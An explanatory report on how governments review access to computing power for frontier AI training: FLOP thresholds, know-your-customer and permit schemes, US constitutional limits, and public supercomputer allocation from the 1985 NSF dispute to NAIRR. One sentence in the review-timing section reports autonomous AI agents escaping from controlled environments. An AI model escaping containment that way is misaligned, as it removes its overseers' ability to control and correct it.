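# Government Review of Access to Computing Power for Training Frontier AI

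## What it means to review access to training compute

An access review is any check, by a government or on its behalf, that someone must pass before using large-scale computing power or a shared dataset. Access reviews matter for AI because training frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, requires specialised chips in quantities that few organisations own, so many developers rent them. Providers that rent out chips, and operators of public machines that researchers apply to use, learn of very large requests before the computing begins, and a government can attach conditions at that point. Officials and legislators have proposed conditions ranging from notifying an agency to obtaining a federal permit to train.

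### Training runs, and who supplies the chips

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure that its designers choose beforehand. At the start of training, the parameters are close to random. The training program feeds the model a batch of data, often text with the next word held back, and measures the error in the model's predictions, called the loss. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch. The whole computation is called a training run. Its longest stage has usually been pre-training on a broad range of data. Shorter stages follow, such as fine-tuning on examples of a particular task. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, describes fine-tuning as far less demanding than pre-training.

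One chip cannot do this in any useful time, and the parameters of a frontier model do not fit in one chip's memory. Developers therefore divide both the data and the model among thousands of chips. Each adjustment depends on results from all of them, so the chips must exchange numbers at every step over very fast connections. That is why frontier training tends to happen in a few large buildings rather than on spare machines scattered around the world. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) described data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips each. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* collects estimates that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

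Some developers run their own data centres. Others rent from a commercial cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, because data centres of this size cost so much to build. Scientists may also get time on a public supercomputer. In the United States, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It puts the Department of Energy in charge of combining its supercomputers and scientific data into one AI research platform, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).

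The distinction between owning and renting compute is not always clear. Google sells cloud capacity and also trains its own models on it, and OpenAI and Anthropic developed in close partnership with cloud companies. A rule that covered only sales to outside customers would miss much of frontier training, so Heim and colleagues want a compute provider's duties to apply to in-house use as well. Otherwise a company could avoid the check by claiming not to be a customer.

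### Counting a training run

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that chips do in bulk. A chip's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second. The size of a training run is a total, in FLOP. The relation between them is that of a car's speed to the distance it has covered:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

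Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Legislators have used 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for training runs. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, can do roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at peak, or 4 × 10^14 at 40% utilisation. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. To finish in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), a developer needs roughly 32,000 chips, or about 43,000 if utilisation drops to 30%. A run of 10^25 FLOP, another common legal threshold, needs only about 3,200 chips for the same 90 days at 40% utilisation.

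Some rules set a threshold on computing capacity instead of total computation. The US export rule of November 2026 sets its threshold at a combined chip speed that TechCrunch estimates is equal to about 750 H100s, as reported in *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). On the assumptions above, 750 such chips would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A capacity threshold therefore covers customers far below the frontier, regardless of how they use the chips. A threshold on total FLOP applies to a particular run, and someone has to add up the operations.

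There is no agreed standard for which operations count toward a model's training compute. Published estimates usually include only the final pre-training run, not earlier test runs or later fine-tuning. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that the European Union's AI Act adds up the compute from all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including the generation of synthetic training data. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a covered model as new if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The same model can therefore be above a compute threshold under one counting method and below it under another.

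### Four forms of review and three moments for it

Notification is the mildest form of review. A developer, or the company that rents it chips, tells an agency about a training run above a certain size. The developer doesn't need the agency's approval to go ahead with the run.

A know-your-customer check requires the compute provider to establish who the customer is, who owns it and sometimes what it intends to do. Banks do this under anti-money-laundering rules. Airlines verify passengers' identities and must turn some of them away. Heim and colleagues cite both as precedents for compute. A customer who can prove the required facts gets access to the compute without anyone judging the merits of the project.

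A committee that allocates computing time makes exactly that judgement. When applicants request more hours than a public machine has, a panel compares their proposals, and a sound project can lose to a better one. The rejected applicant can still buy time elsewhere. Under a permit requirement, however, the law forbids the training run until an official approves it, even if the applicant owns the hardware.

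This order of strictness holds for the typical applicant but not for all applicants. A customer check that excludes every company with a parent in a certain country is effectively a ban on those companies, and is stricter for them than any committee's review would be.

The timing of a review matters as much as its form. A government can review a project before access, when a customer asks for capacity; before training, when a developer has the chips and a plan for a particular run; or before release, when the developer wants to offer the finished model to others. The earlier the review, the less there is to examine. Before access, a reviewer knows the applicant and the stated purpose. Before training, the reviewer can also estimate the size of the run but cannot yet test the model, and size is an imperfect guide to what the model will be able to do. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored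 close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which is a fair point about the measurement but would not help an official who had to decide beforehand.

Evaluators can test the finished model before release. But by then thieves can copy its parameters, and the developer may already be using it internally. Harm can also occur before release. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September 2026 ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills after autonomous AI agents escaped from controlled environments.

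Reports on the same bill disagree about when the review would happen. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar as requiring a permit to work on advanced AI, while *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a pause on development followed by federal approval before deployment. The timing determines whether a developer renting 32,000 chips would be refused before or after paying for 69 million chip-hours.

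### Why check at the compute stage, and why not

One argument for reviewing access to compute is that few companies can provide tens of thousands of linked chips, so an agency can deal with a short list of firms instead of everyone who writes AI software. Developers can also estimate the compute a run will need, and others can verify the amount afterwards. A high threshold exempts small companies and most academics. Providers already keep many of the necessary records because they bill for usage. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use billing records and basic technical data to distinguish a large training run from the everyday operation of a finished model, and to measure the compute the run used, without opening the customer's code. Finally, a provider can suspend access during a run, whereas nobody can shut off a model once its parameters are on other people's computers.

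One objection to these reviews is that compute is only a proxy for danger, and the amount needed for a given result falls as algorithms improve. By the estimates in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, so after three years a developer could match an old result with a sixteenth of the operations. A provider also cannot confirm what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a promised safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data, so the check is either shallow or breaches confidentiality. If the provider trains models too, the customer would be handing its plans to a competitor. Developers may also move to countries with looser rules, and Heim and colleagues concede that their scheme depends on other governments adopting it. They expect only a limited effect on competition, because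 the duties would fall on workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. That is plausible for start-ups, but it does less to reassure a foreign government that rents from American clouds and doesn't want Washington to know what it is training. Research into ways of proving facts about a run without revealing its contents may reduce the technical objections, but it will not reduce the incentive to move to less strict countries.

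### Regulating other people's compute, or setting terms for one's own

A government that orders a private cloud to check its customers, or forbids a company to train in its own building, acts as a regulator. It needs a law authorizing the order, and in the United States a court can strike the order down if the statute or the Constitution does not allow it. Whether existing law grants this power is not always obvious. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026), an analysis of the November rule, notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had once advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside its rules.

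A government has more freedom to set conditions on the use of a supercomputer it owns than on the use of privately owned machines. It has to choose among users anyway, and it can set terms much as a landlord does. There are legal limits on this too, but applicants are asking to use the government's property, not defending the use of their own. However, a national laboratory's terms of use bind only the people who want to use its machines, so a company with its own data centre can ignore them.

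A government has similar leverage as a buyer. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits for frontier models. Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), warns that such commitments could appear in procurement terms and bind suppliers that never signed. A supplier could refuse those terms and lose the contract, but refusing the same audits would be illegal if Congress required them by statute.

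### "Super intelligence" in federal documents, and the law in December 2026

On the day of the accord, the president also signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their writing. The order's full text, printed in the Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, keeps the existing statutory definition of AI for the new terms for now. The order changes no statutes or earlier regulations. It calls for draft legislation on a new definition within 60 days, but only Congress could enact it. Until then, "SI model weights" in a summary of an export rule means the parameters of an AI model. Sanders and Casar use a different term, "artificial superintelligence", for what they want to ban, which is a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could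 plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

At the start of December 2026, no federal statute requires a developer to get permission before training a model in the United States. The main binding federal control on rented compute is an export rule that took effect on 19 November. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026), the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, wherever it is, that provides more than a set capacity to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to share models with the government before release, but they may decline.

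Congress could change this in 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), find bipartisan support for binding rules on frontier developers, but expect divided government to leave their scope and timing uncertain. Congress may act on chip exports first. Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), report a bipartisan push to add export restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one circulating text would permanently bar China from remote access to the most advanced chips.

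## The police power and its limits before AI

A US state can regulate a data centre under its police power, the general authority to make laws for health, safety and welfare, without a special grant from the Constitution. That power extends to private property unless the Constitution or a federal statute prevents it. Courts defined its limits in disputes over grain, milk, eyeglasses and pork. To apply their rulings to compute, suppose that a state requires any data centre within its borders to obtain approval before a customer trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. This statute is hypothetical, so any conclusion about it is analysis rather than decided law.

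### Grain, milk and eyeglasses

In the 1870s, farmers in seven or eight western states sent grain east through Chicago, where tall warehouses called elevators moved it from railway cars into ships. The nine firms that controlled the city's fourteen elevators agreed on prices each year. An Illinois law of 1871 capped the charge for storage and made it an offence to run an elevator without a licence from the county's circuit court. Applicants had to name the owners or company officers and post a $10,000 bond, and the court could revoke the licence of anyone who broke the rules. Munn & Scott, which had built its elevator in 1862 with its own money, charged more than the cap and never took out a licence. A Chicago court fined the firm $100.

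The firm argued that Illinois had deprived it of property without due process of law, which the Fourteenth Amendment forbids. In March 1877, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it by seven votes to two in *Munn v. Illinois*. Chief Justice Morrison Waite reasoned that an owner who puts property to a use on which the public depends must accept public control of that use for as long as it continues. He upheld the law even though no earlier statute was quite like it, since the business was new and had grown fast, and even though the elevator was older than the law. Both points apply easily to data centres. Waite wrote mainly about the price cap, but the firm had also challenged the licence, and the Court upheld both.

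Justice Stephen Field objected in dissent that the public has an interest in nearly every trade, so a legislature could now fix the rent of every house. His view gained ground in the 1890s, when the Court pulled back from *Munn* and insisted that judges could review whether a rate was reasonable. It still upheld a New York cap on grain elevator charges in 1892. Companies continued to argue that states could control prices only in a few special businesses "affected with a public interest".

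The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934). After milk prices collapsed, New York set up a Milk Control Board in 1933, which fixed the shop price of a quart at nine cents. A Rochester grocer named Nebbia sold two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread for eighteen cents, in effect giving the bread away, and a court convicted him. Five justices upheld the conviction. Justice Owen Roberts wrote for them that there is no closed class of businesses open to regulation. Due process, he wrote, demands only that a law not be unreasonable, arbitrary or capricious, and that its means have a real and substantial relation to its aim.

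New York had prepared carefully, with 13 public hearings, 254 witnesses and a printed report of 473 pages. Two decades later, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955) showed that a state didn't need to prepare so thoroughly. Oklahoma had forbidden opticians, who grind lenses and fit frames, to put old lenses into new frames without a prescription from an optometrist or ophthalmologist. A lower court thought this pointless, since an optician can measure a broken lens with an instrument. The justices conceded that the rule might often be needless and wasteful, but unanimously upheld it because the legislature *might* have concluded that prescriptions mattered often enough to require one every time.

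Lawyers call this the rational-basis test, and courts still apply it to economic rules. The Institute for Justice's *Williamson v. Lee Optical (1955)*, a critical account by a libertarian law firm, stresses that the Court deferred to the legislature even after admitting that opticians often did not need the prescription. That is a fair complaint about the test, but it also shows how hard it is for a law to fail it.

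A court would very probably uphold the invented statute. It wouldn't strike the statute down merely because FLOP are an imperfect proxy for danger. Oklahoma's law exempted sellers of ready-made glasses, and the Court answered, in FindLaw's summary, that a state may address a problem one step at a time. Requiring approval for each very large job is more intrusive than the Illinois licence, which covered the warehouse and not the individual shipments. But Roberts wrote in *Nebbia* that a state may attach conditions to the right to do business and may prohibit some businesses altogether.

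A due-process challenge would be more likely to succeed if the approving agency had no criteria and no deadline, or if it refused one developer what it allowed another in the same position. This analysis also assumes that training is ordinary economic activity. If a court treated training as speech, the lenient test would not apply, and the approval requirement could be a prior restraint, which is a rule that forbids speech until an official approves it.

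### Congress needs a listed power, and an agency needs a statute

Congress could not pass the same law on the same authority. As Waite explained in *Munn*, the states kept all the powers of the British Parliament except those that the people reserved or gave to the national government. Congress has only the powers the people gave it, which are listed in the Constitution. Since the list includes no general power over health and safety, a federal safety law has to rest on another power, usually the power to regulate commerce among the states. That power is broad but limited. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because having a gun in a school zone is not an economic activity.

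A federal permit requirement for very large training runs would fall well within Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. Companies that rent out chips have many customers in other states. A developer that trains a model in its own data center usually does so to sell access to it nationwide.

A federal agency has only the authority that a statute gives it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced this limit in the 1970s, when it wanted to use one pesticide company's test data to judge another company's product. A 1972 statute barred the EPA from using trade secrets this way unless the first company agreed. The EPA argued that "trade secrets" meant little more than formulas and manufacturing processes. Companies sued, and several courts held that safety data could be trade secrets too. Those rulings kept the EPA from using much of the data until Congress rewrote the law in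 1978, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

Courts have since become stricter about agencies' claims to broad power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency could make a decision of vast economic and political significance. An agency that required training permits under an old, general statute would have to reconcile that requirement with the ruling.

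### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Commerce Clause also restricts the states, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this the dormant Commerce Clause. A state may almost never favour its own businesses over out-of-state ones. A law that treats both alike faces a more lenient test, which the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970).

In *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.*, the U.S. Supreme Court announced that an even-handed law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefit. Bruce Church grew superior cantaloupes in Parker, Arizona, and packed them at its plant in California in boxes bearing the California packer's name. An Arizona official ordered the company to stop shipping the melons out of state unless it packed them first, which would have cost about $200,000 for a crop worth $700,000. The Court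 struck down the order because the benefit to Arizona, getting credit for good melons, did not justify that burden. Casebriefs' *Loren J. Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc*, a student summary, notes the Court's particular suspicion of laws that make companies do work in the home state that they could do more efficiently elsewhere.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder. The case concerned California's Proposition 12, which 63 percent of voters approved in 2018. The law forbids the sale of whole pork from breeding pigs "confined in a cruel manner", according to Tidgren's *California's Proposition 12 Survives Supreme Court Challenge*. California imports nearly all its pork, so the cost of roomier pens fell mostly on farmers in other states. The producers didn't allege that California meant to discriminate against outsiders.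 They lost five to four, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal organization, reports that Chief Justice John Roberts and three colleagues thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden and would have sent the case back for a decision under *Pike*.

A Commerce Clause challenge to the hypothetical statute looks weak. The approval rule applies only to data centres inside the state, and it treats a local start-up no better than a company from Texas. It also tends to push work out of the state, because customers who dislike the review can rent chips elsewhere, whereas Arizona's order pulled work in.

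A challenger would have to rely on the burden of delay. If the roughly 32,000 chips needed for a 90-day run at the threshold stood idle while the agency decided, each week of waiting would waste more than five million chip-hours. That is a real burden, and the four dissenting justices in *Ross* might have let a company try to prove it excessive. But the company can avoid it by choosing another state before it signs a lease, and the review protects public safety, which courts take more seriously than a state's interest in the reputation of its melons.

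The challenge would become strong if the state exempted its own developers. It would also improve if the state counted operations performed elsewhere. If a developer does 6 × 10^25 FLOP in each of two states, neither half reaches the threshold, so a state can require approval only by adding them together. Refusing approval would then block a run that is half outside its borders. The state could cite the pork ruling in response, since Proposition 12 also changed what happened on distant farms. But California was regulating sales inside California, and the hypothetical statute is not limited to in-state sales.

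Congress can settle these questions by statute. The Supreme Court let Illinois regulate its grain elevators "until Congress acts", and a federal statute on AI training could entirely displace a state's approval rule.

### When a regulation becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and the Fourteenth applies that duty to the states. If a state seizes land for a road, it owes compensation. Cases are harder when the owner keeps the property but loses some of its uses.

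The standard test for a regulatory taking comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys above the station, and the city refused because the building was a landmark. The Supreme Court found no taking. The owner could still run the terminal as it always had and earn a reasonable return. Courts now weigh the economic impact of a rule, its interference with reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. The Supreme Court repeated these factors in *Monsanto*.

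Under those factors, the owner of a data centre would probably lose. It could still rent out its chips for smaller training runs and for running finished models, and the state's purpose is to prevent harm. An owner that built a site for one very large customer before anyone had proposed the law has a better argument that the law upset its expectations. It might also invoke the Contracts Clause, which limits state laws that impair existing contracts. But the site would still be worth a great deal because its chips have other uses, and courts rarely find a taking under *Penn Central* when so much value remains.

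*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned physical entry, against which owners have more protection. A California regulation let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that this was a taking however small the economic loss, because the state had given outsiders a right to enter private land. The Court treated traditional inspections differently, and said that a government may usually require access for reasonable health and safety inspections as a condition of a licence.

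An approval requirement that involves only paperwork gives nobody a right to enter. If the state also sent inspectors to check the chips, the inspection exception would probably cover their visits, although searches of business records raise a separate question under the Fourth Amendment. If the state demanded free chip-hours for its universities as a condition of approval, that demand would be much harder to defend because it has nothing to do with inspection.

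### Trade secrets as the price of approval

Any serious review of a training run requires information about it, which might include the model's design, the data and the planned safety tests. Competitors would pay well for some of that information. Pesticide makers faced the same problem half a century ago, and their dispute is the closest older case on government review of a product before it is sold.

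A 1947 federal law required companies to register a pesticide before selling it and to supply test data on request. In 1972 Congress turned this largely clerical system into a safety review, under which the EPA had to determine that a product would not cause unreasonable harm to the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted. Developing a pesticide could take 14 to 22 years, and the company brought to market only one of every 10,000 chemicals it tested.

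The 1978 amendments let the EPA rely on such data from one company when a rival applied to register a product, which saved the rival from repeating the tests. They also let the EPA release most of the safety data to the public. Monsanto sued and claimed that both uses were takings. A trial court agreed and barred the EPA from using the provisions.

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with Monsanto that the Fifth Amendment protects a trade secret if state law treats it as property, even though it is intangible. The value of a secret lies in keeping it from others, so disclosure destroys the owner's property even if the owner can still use the information. The EPA argued that federal law had displaced Missouri's property law, but the justices rejected this because the same reasoning would let Congress abolish any property right without paying the owner.

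Whether a taking had occurred then depended on what the statute provided when the company handed over its data:

| Data submitted | What the statute provided at the time | Taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing on the use or release of safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for designated trade secrets, and no use of them for rivals without consent | Possible, if the company is not fully compensated |
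| From 1 October 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients, payment for use by rivals up to year 15, and public release of most safety data | No |

The Court treated Monsanto's submission of the newest data as a voluntary exchange. Monsanto knew the conditions, which were rationally related to a legitimate government interest, and submitted the data anyway because it wanted the economic advantages of registration. The Court added in a footnote that Monsanto could keep its secrets by selling only abroad. Giving up the American market was not a realistic choice for a company based in Missouri, so the reasoning is more convincing about fair notice than about consent. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented in part, arguing that publishing the oldest data would also be a taking, even though the statute had not promised to keep them secret.

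The Court lifted the injunction against the EPA's programme because a company that can sue for compensation afterwards cannot stop a taking that a statute authorizes for a public use. A developer with a good claim about its trade secrets might therefore win compensation but be unable to stop the review.

If the invented statute followed the 1978 approach and specified from the start who could read an application and when it would become public, a developer that applied would have little ground for complaint. In *Monsanto* the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a 1919 ruling that a manufacturer's right to keep its processes secret is subject to a state's police power to require fair disclosure of a product's nature. The developer could also avoid disclosure more easily than Monsanto could, because it could train in another state and still sell the model everywhere. The statute doesn't regulate sales.

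The comparison is imperfect, though. Monsanto had to satisfy the EPA before selling a finished chemical it had already tested. A developer would have to reveal its plans before the model existed, when they are less useful for judging danger and more useful to a competitor. The data centre would also be the applicant, while the secrets would belong to its customer, which may compete with it.

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) later also narrowed the idea of a bargain. The government had ordered raisin growers to hand over part of their crop and defended this as a condition of selling raisins. The Supreme Court rejected that defense, holding that selling produce is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property, and it distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous substances. A state with a training-approval law would have to persuade judges that a frontier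 model is closer to a hazardous product, such as a pesticide, than to ordinary produce. Evidence of dangerous capabilities would help, even though the rational-basis test doesn't require any.

The takings claim would be strongest if the state promised secrecy and then broke that promise. Boyd, writing on the case in the Indiana Law Journal, described the holding as requiring compensation when the government appropriates data after an explicit assurance of secrecy. Developers would press for such an assurance before disclosing anything, and legislators would be tempted to give it. If the state later published the applications, or used one developer's safety tests to approve another's run, it could owe the developer that submitted the material the market value of what that developer lost.

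## Public supercomputers and datasets: review as a condition of use

A government that pays for a supercomputer can decide by contract who uses it, without relying on the police power. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, tried this in 1985, but the universities that were to run the machines refused to sign.

### The 1985 dispute over foreign researchers

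Early that year NSF announced $200 million for supercomputer centres at four universities, so that thousands of academics could use machines they could not have bought. The centres would do no classified work, but NSF's draft contracts barred citizens of China and of countries in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, from using them. According to Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses*, the government had never before sought such a limit on a supercomputer that processed unclassified data.

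University officials objected that the clause restricted academic freedom. NSF then offered a milder one, which required each centre to follow whatever national policy the government later adopted. San Diego accepted it, as did the consortium behind the Princeton centre, which kept the option of withdrawing. Illinois and Cornell rejected even the milder clause, and NSF dropped the requirement for them.

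The pressure came from the Defense Department. Its official in charge of technology exports, Stephen Bryen, told the New York Times that Soviet access would pose a "serious threat". *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers* (Sanger, 1985) reported that Bryen thought a country that refused to sell the machines to its adversaries but let them use the machines on its own soil had lost the export-control battle in a single step. (The export rule of November 2026 on rented chips rests on much the same reasoning.) Officials feared that visitors would work on weapons or codes, or learn enough to copy the hardware. The universities' best answer was the department's own promise. *Curb on Campus Computers*, a New York Times analysis from that August, reported that the Pentagon had said just months earlier that it would step in only to protect classified or potentially classified research.

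A committee of agencies met on 12 August to settle the matter. Its declassified papers, the State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), count 65 supercomputers in the United States outside the Defense Department: 29 at government sites, 30 privately owned and six at universities. For machines the government owned and ran, nearly every agency favoured a complete ban on users from countries under Western export controls. The Energy Department and the White House science office asked to hear the evidence of a threat before deciding.

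For university and company machines, the committee had three options. It could bar these users through the visa system, bar them but grant exceptions case by case, or admit them under supervision, with each centre's managers screening their programs. The first was the simplest and would have affected few people, but it would have stopped harmless science. The third would have let that science continue, but managers would have had to enforce the rules, and they had no good way to watch users at remote terminals. Supervised access also conflicted with foreign policy. The United States and Japan, then the only makers of supercomputers, had agreed to sell them abroad only to buyers who kept the same nationals away, and the United States could hardly demand this of foreign buyers while applying looser rules at home.

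The committee also grouped the new NSF centres with the private machines, although the government was paying for them. The distinction between owning a machine and funding one matters beyond 1985. An owner can refuse a user, but a funder has to persuade the recipient to accept a condition, and the recipient can turn down the money. Arthur Kusinski, an NSF lawyer, told Physics Today that the government would have little control, apart from visas, over a university that raised its own money.

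### What NSDD-189 settled

President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 on 21 September 1985, during this argument. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines this as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary or industrial work. The products of such research are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, agencies must use classification, and each must decide whether to classify the research before it awards the grant. Agencies may not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified fundamental research except as US statutes provide.

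Read generously, the ban on restricting the "conduct" of research would cover a rule about who may use a computer. But the directive doesn't mention computers, and the exception at the end could allow many restrictions because export controls rest on a statute. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that the directive and the memorandum sent out with it left the administration a loophole. The agencies did not treat the directive as settling the matter and were still debating restrictions in the autumn.

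A White House (1985) statement made the directive public on 27 September. The same day, NSF's director, Erich Bloch, sent the committee a five-page letter proposing an alternative to a ban. According to Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers*, the centres would keep the machines in locked rooms staffed around the clock and require a password from every user. Peer reviewers would examine most research proposals before anyone got time. The centres would meter use by the millisecond, tell users that they could run only the work they had proposed, and send lists of users to NSF, where the intelligence agencies could see them. Bloch argued that a scarce and closely metered machine would be hard to use for secret work, because an abuser would attract attention or fail to get more time.

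NSF also tried to measure how many researchers the proposed policy might exclude. An official there, John Connolly, ran the names of 700 principal investigators through State Department computers and found two, both Czech, or about 0.3 percent. Connolly called this "at most" a 1 percent problem. But the check covered only principal investigators, who lead projects, so it could have missed their students, who often do the computing. Bryen doubted that the government could administer exceptions in any meaningful way.

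In November the American Physical Society called the proposed limits "an unprecedented intrusion into institutional academic freedom". It accepted that the government could classify information but objected to rules on who could enter an unclassified facility. By February 1986 the government had "apparently won" its battle for stringent restrictions, according to *Big Brother Wins Another*, a Los Angeles Times editorial that opposed them. The editorial suggested that if a particular scholar was dangerous, the government should refuse that scholar a visa instead of making universities keep them away from a supercomputer.

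The universities accepted merit review, passwords and metering without complaint, but they resisted a test unrelated to the proposal. Nobody in the dispute claimed that researchers had a right to supercomputer time.

### From application to access

Most public machines now work roughly as Bloch described. The Energy Department's INCITE programme, the largest American scheme for open science, allocates up to 60 percent of the time on the big machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. Researchers apply once a year, by early summer.

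Panels of outside scientists first judge scientific merit, meaning whether the project is important and whether it needs a machine of this size. Staff at the computing centres then assess technical readiness, which mostly means whether the applicant's code can keep thousands of chips busy at once. A strong proposal with slow code may get a smaller award elsewhere while the team improves it. AI projects fit this step badly. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) points out that AI workloads are extremely difficult to estimate in advance, and recommends letting users justify a top-up later.

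Once a project is approved, its members go through security checks. INCITE accepts proposals from outside the United States, but the host laboratory verifies each user's identity and citizenship and applies export-control rules to the software and data. The user's institution signs an agreement on matters such as acceptable use and ownership of results. The centre then charges every job to the project's account, so it has a record of who used how many chips and for how long. Teams report on their progress. They can lose some of their hours to other projects if they leave them idle, and can lose access if they break the terms.

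The merit panels look for valuable science, and the security staff check for barred users and controlled technology. Neither group is responsible for predicting what a trained model will be able to do.

Other programmes share this outline but serve different users. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a plan for a shared national pool of computing and data, which NSF began piloting in January 2024. The Genesis Mission is more of a partnership scheme, and the executive order behind it requires the Energy Department to vet outside users and hold them to classification, privacy and export-control rules. In the UK, the AI Research Resource joins the Isambard-AI machine in Bristol to the Dawn machine in Cambridge, and researchers apply mainly through UK Research and Innovation, the national funding body. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers for the European Union and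 partner states, runs AI Factories that offer start-ups and small companies free computing time. California may add a public cluster called CalCompute, and a state consortium must propose how projects would be chosen.

| Programme | Who decides | Main criteria | Safety or ethics test | Time taken | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Energy Department, INCITE | Managers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, advised by outside panels | Scientific merit; need for a very large machine; readiness of the code | Security and export-control checks | About five months, from early summer to November | Apply again the next year |
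| NAIRR, as planned in 2023 | An operating organisation, or a federal agency for its own share | Eligibility for small requests; peer review for larger ones | Criteria on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties | Under two weeks for small requests; quarterly panels for larger ones | Complaints go to an Ethics Advisory Board |
| Genesis Mission | Energy Department | Value to the Mission's scientific goals | Vetting of users; classification, privacy and export rules | The order sets no time | The order creates no right of appeal |
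| UK AI Research Resource | UK Research and Innovation, with the science ministry | Fit with the call; merit; technical need | Terms on responsible research and research security | Varies with the size of the request | Usually a new application |
| EuroHPC AI Factories | EuroHPC with the host sites | Eligibility and technical fit; expert scoring for large requests | Ethics declaration and compliance with EU law | Days for the smallest requests, weeks for the largest | Review of the procedure, not of the experts' judgement |

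The last column shows how weak an applicant's position is. A scientist who loses a competition for public computing time can generally complain only that the organisers broke their own rules, whereas a company can demand reasons and go to court if a regulator forbids it to train a model in its own building.

### What the NAIRR task force recommended

Twelve experts from universities, government and private organisations designed the ethics and security checks in the 2023 plan before anyone had built the system. They spent 18 months on the study, which Congress had ordered in a 2020 law, and proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. The main users would be researchers and students at American universities, non-profit bodies and federal agencies, along with small companies that already held certain federal research awards. Other private researchers would get limited access for work in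 the public interest.

The amount of review would grow with the size of the request. Staff would check a simple form for about $1,000 worth of computing, enough for a class for a semester. A larger research request would need a full proposal with an estimate of the computing required. A panel that met every quarter could accept or reject the proposal, cut the award, or point the applicant to a different machine. Federal agencies would have a share of credits to give to researchers they funded. Where a government machine or dataset already had an approval process, the NAIRR would send users through it.

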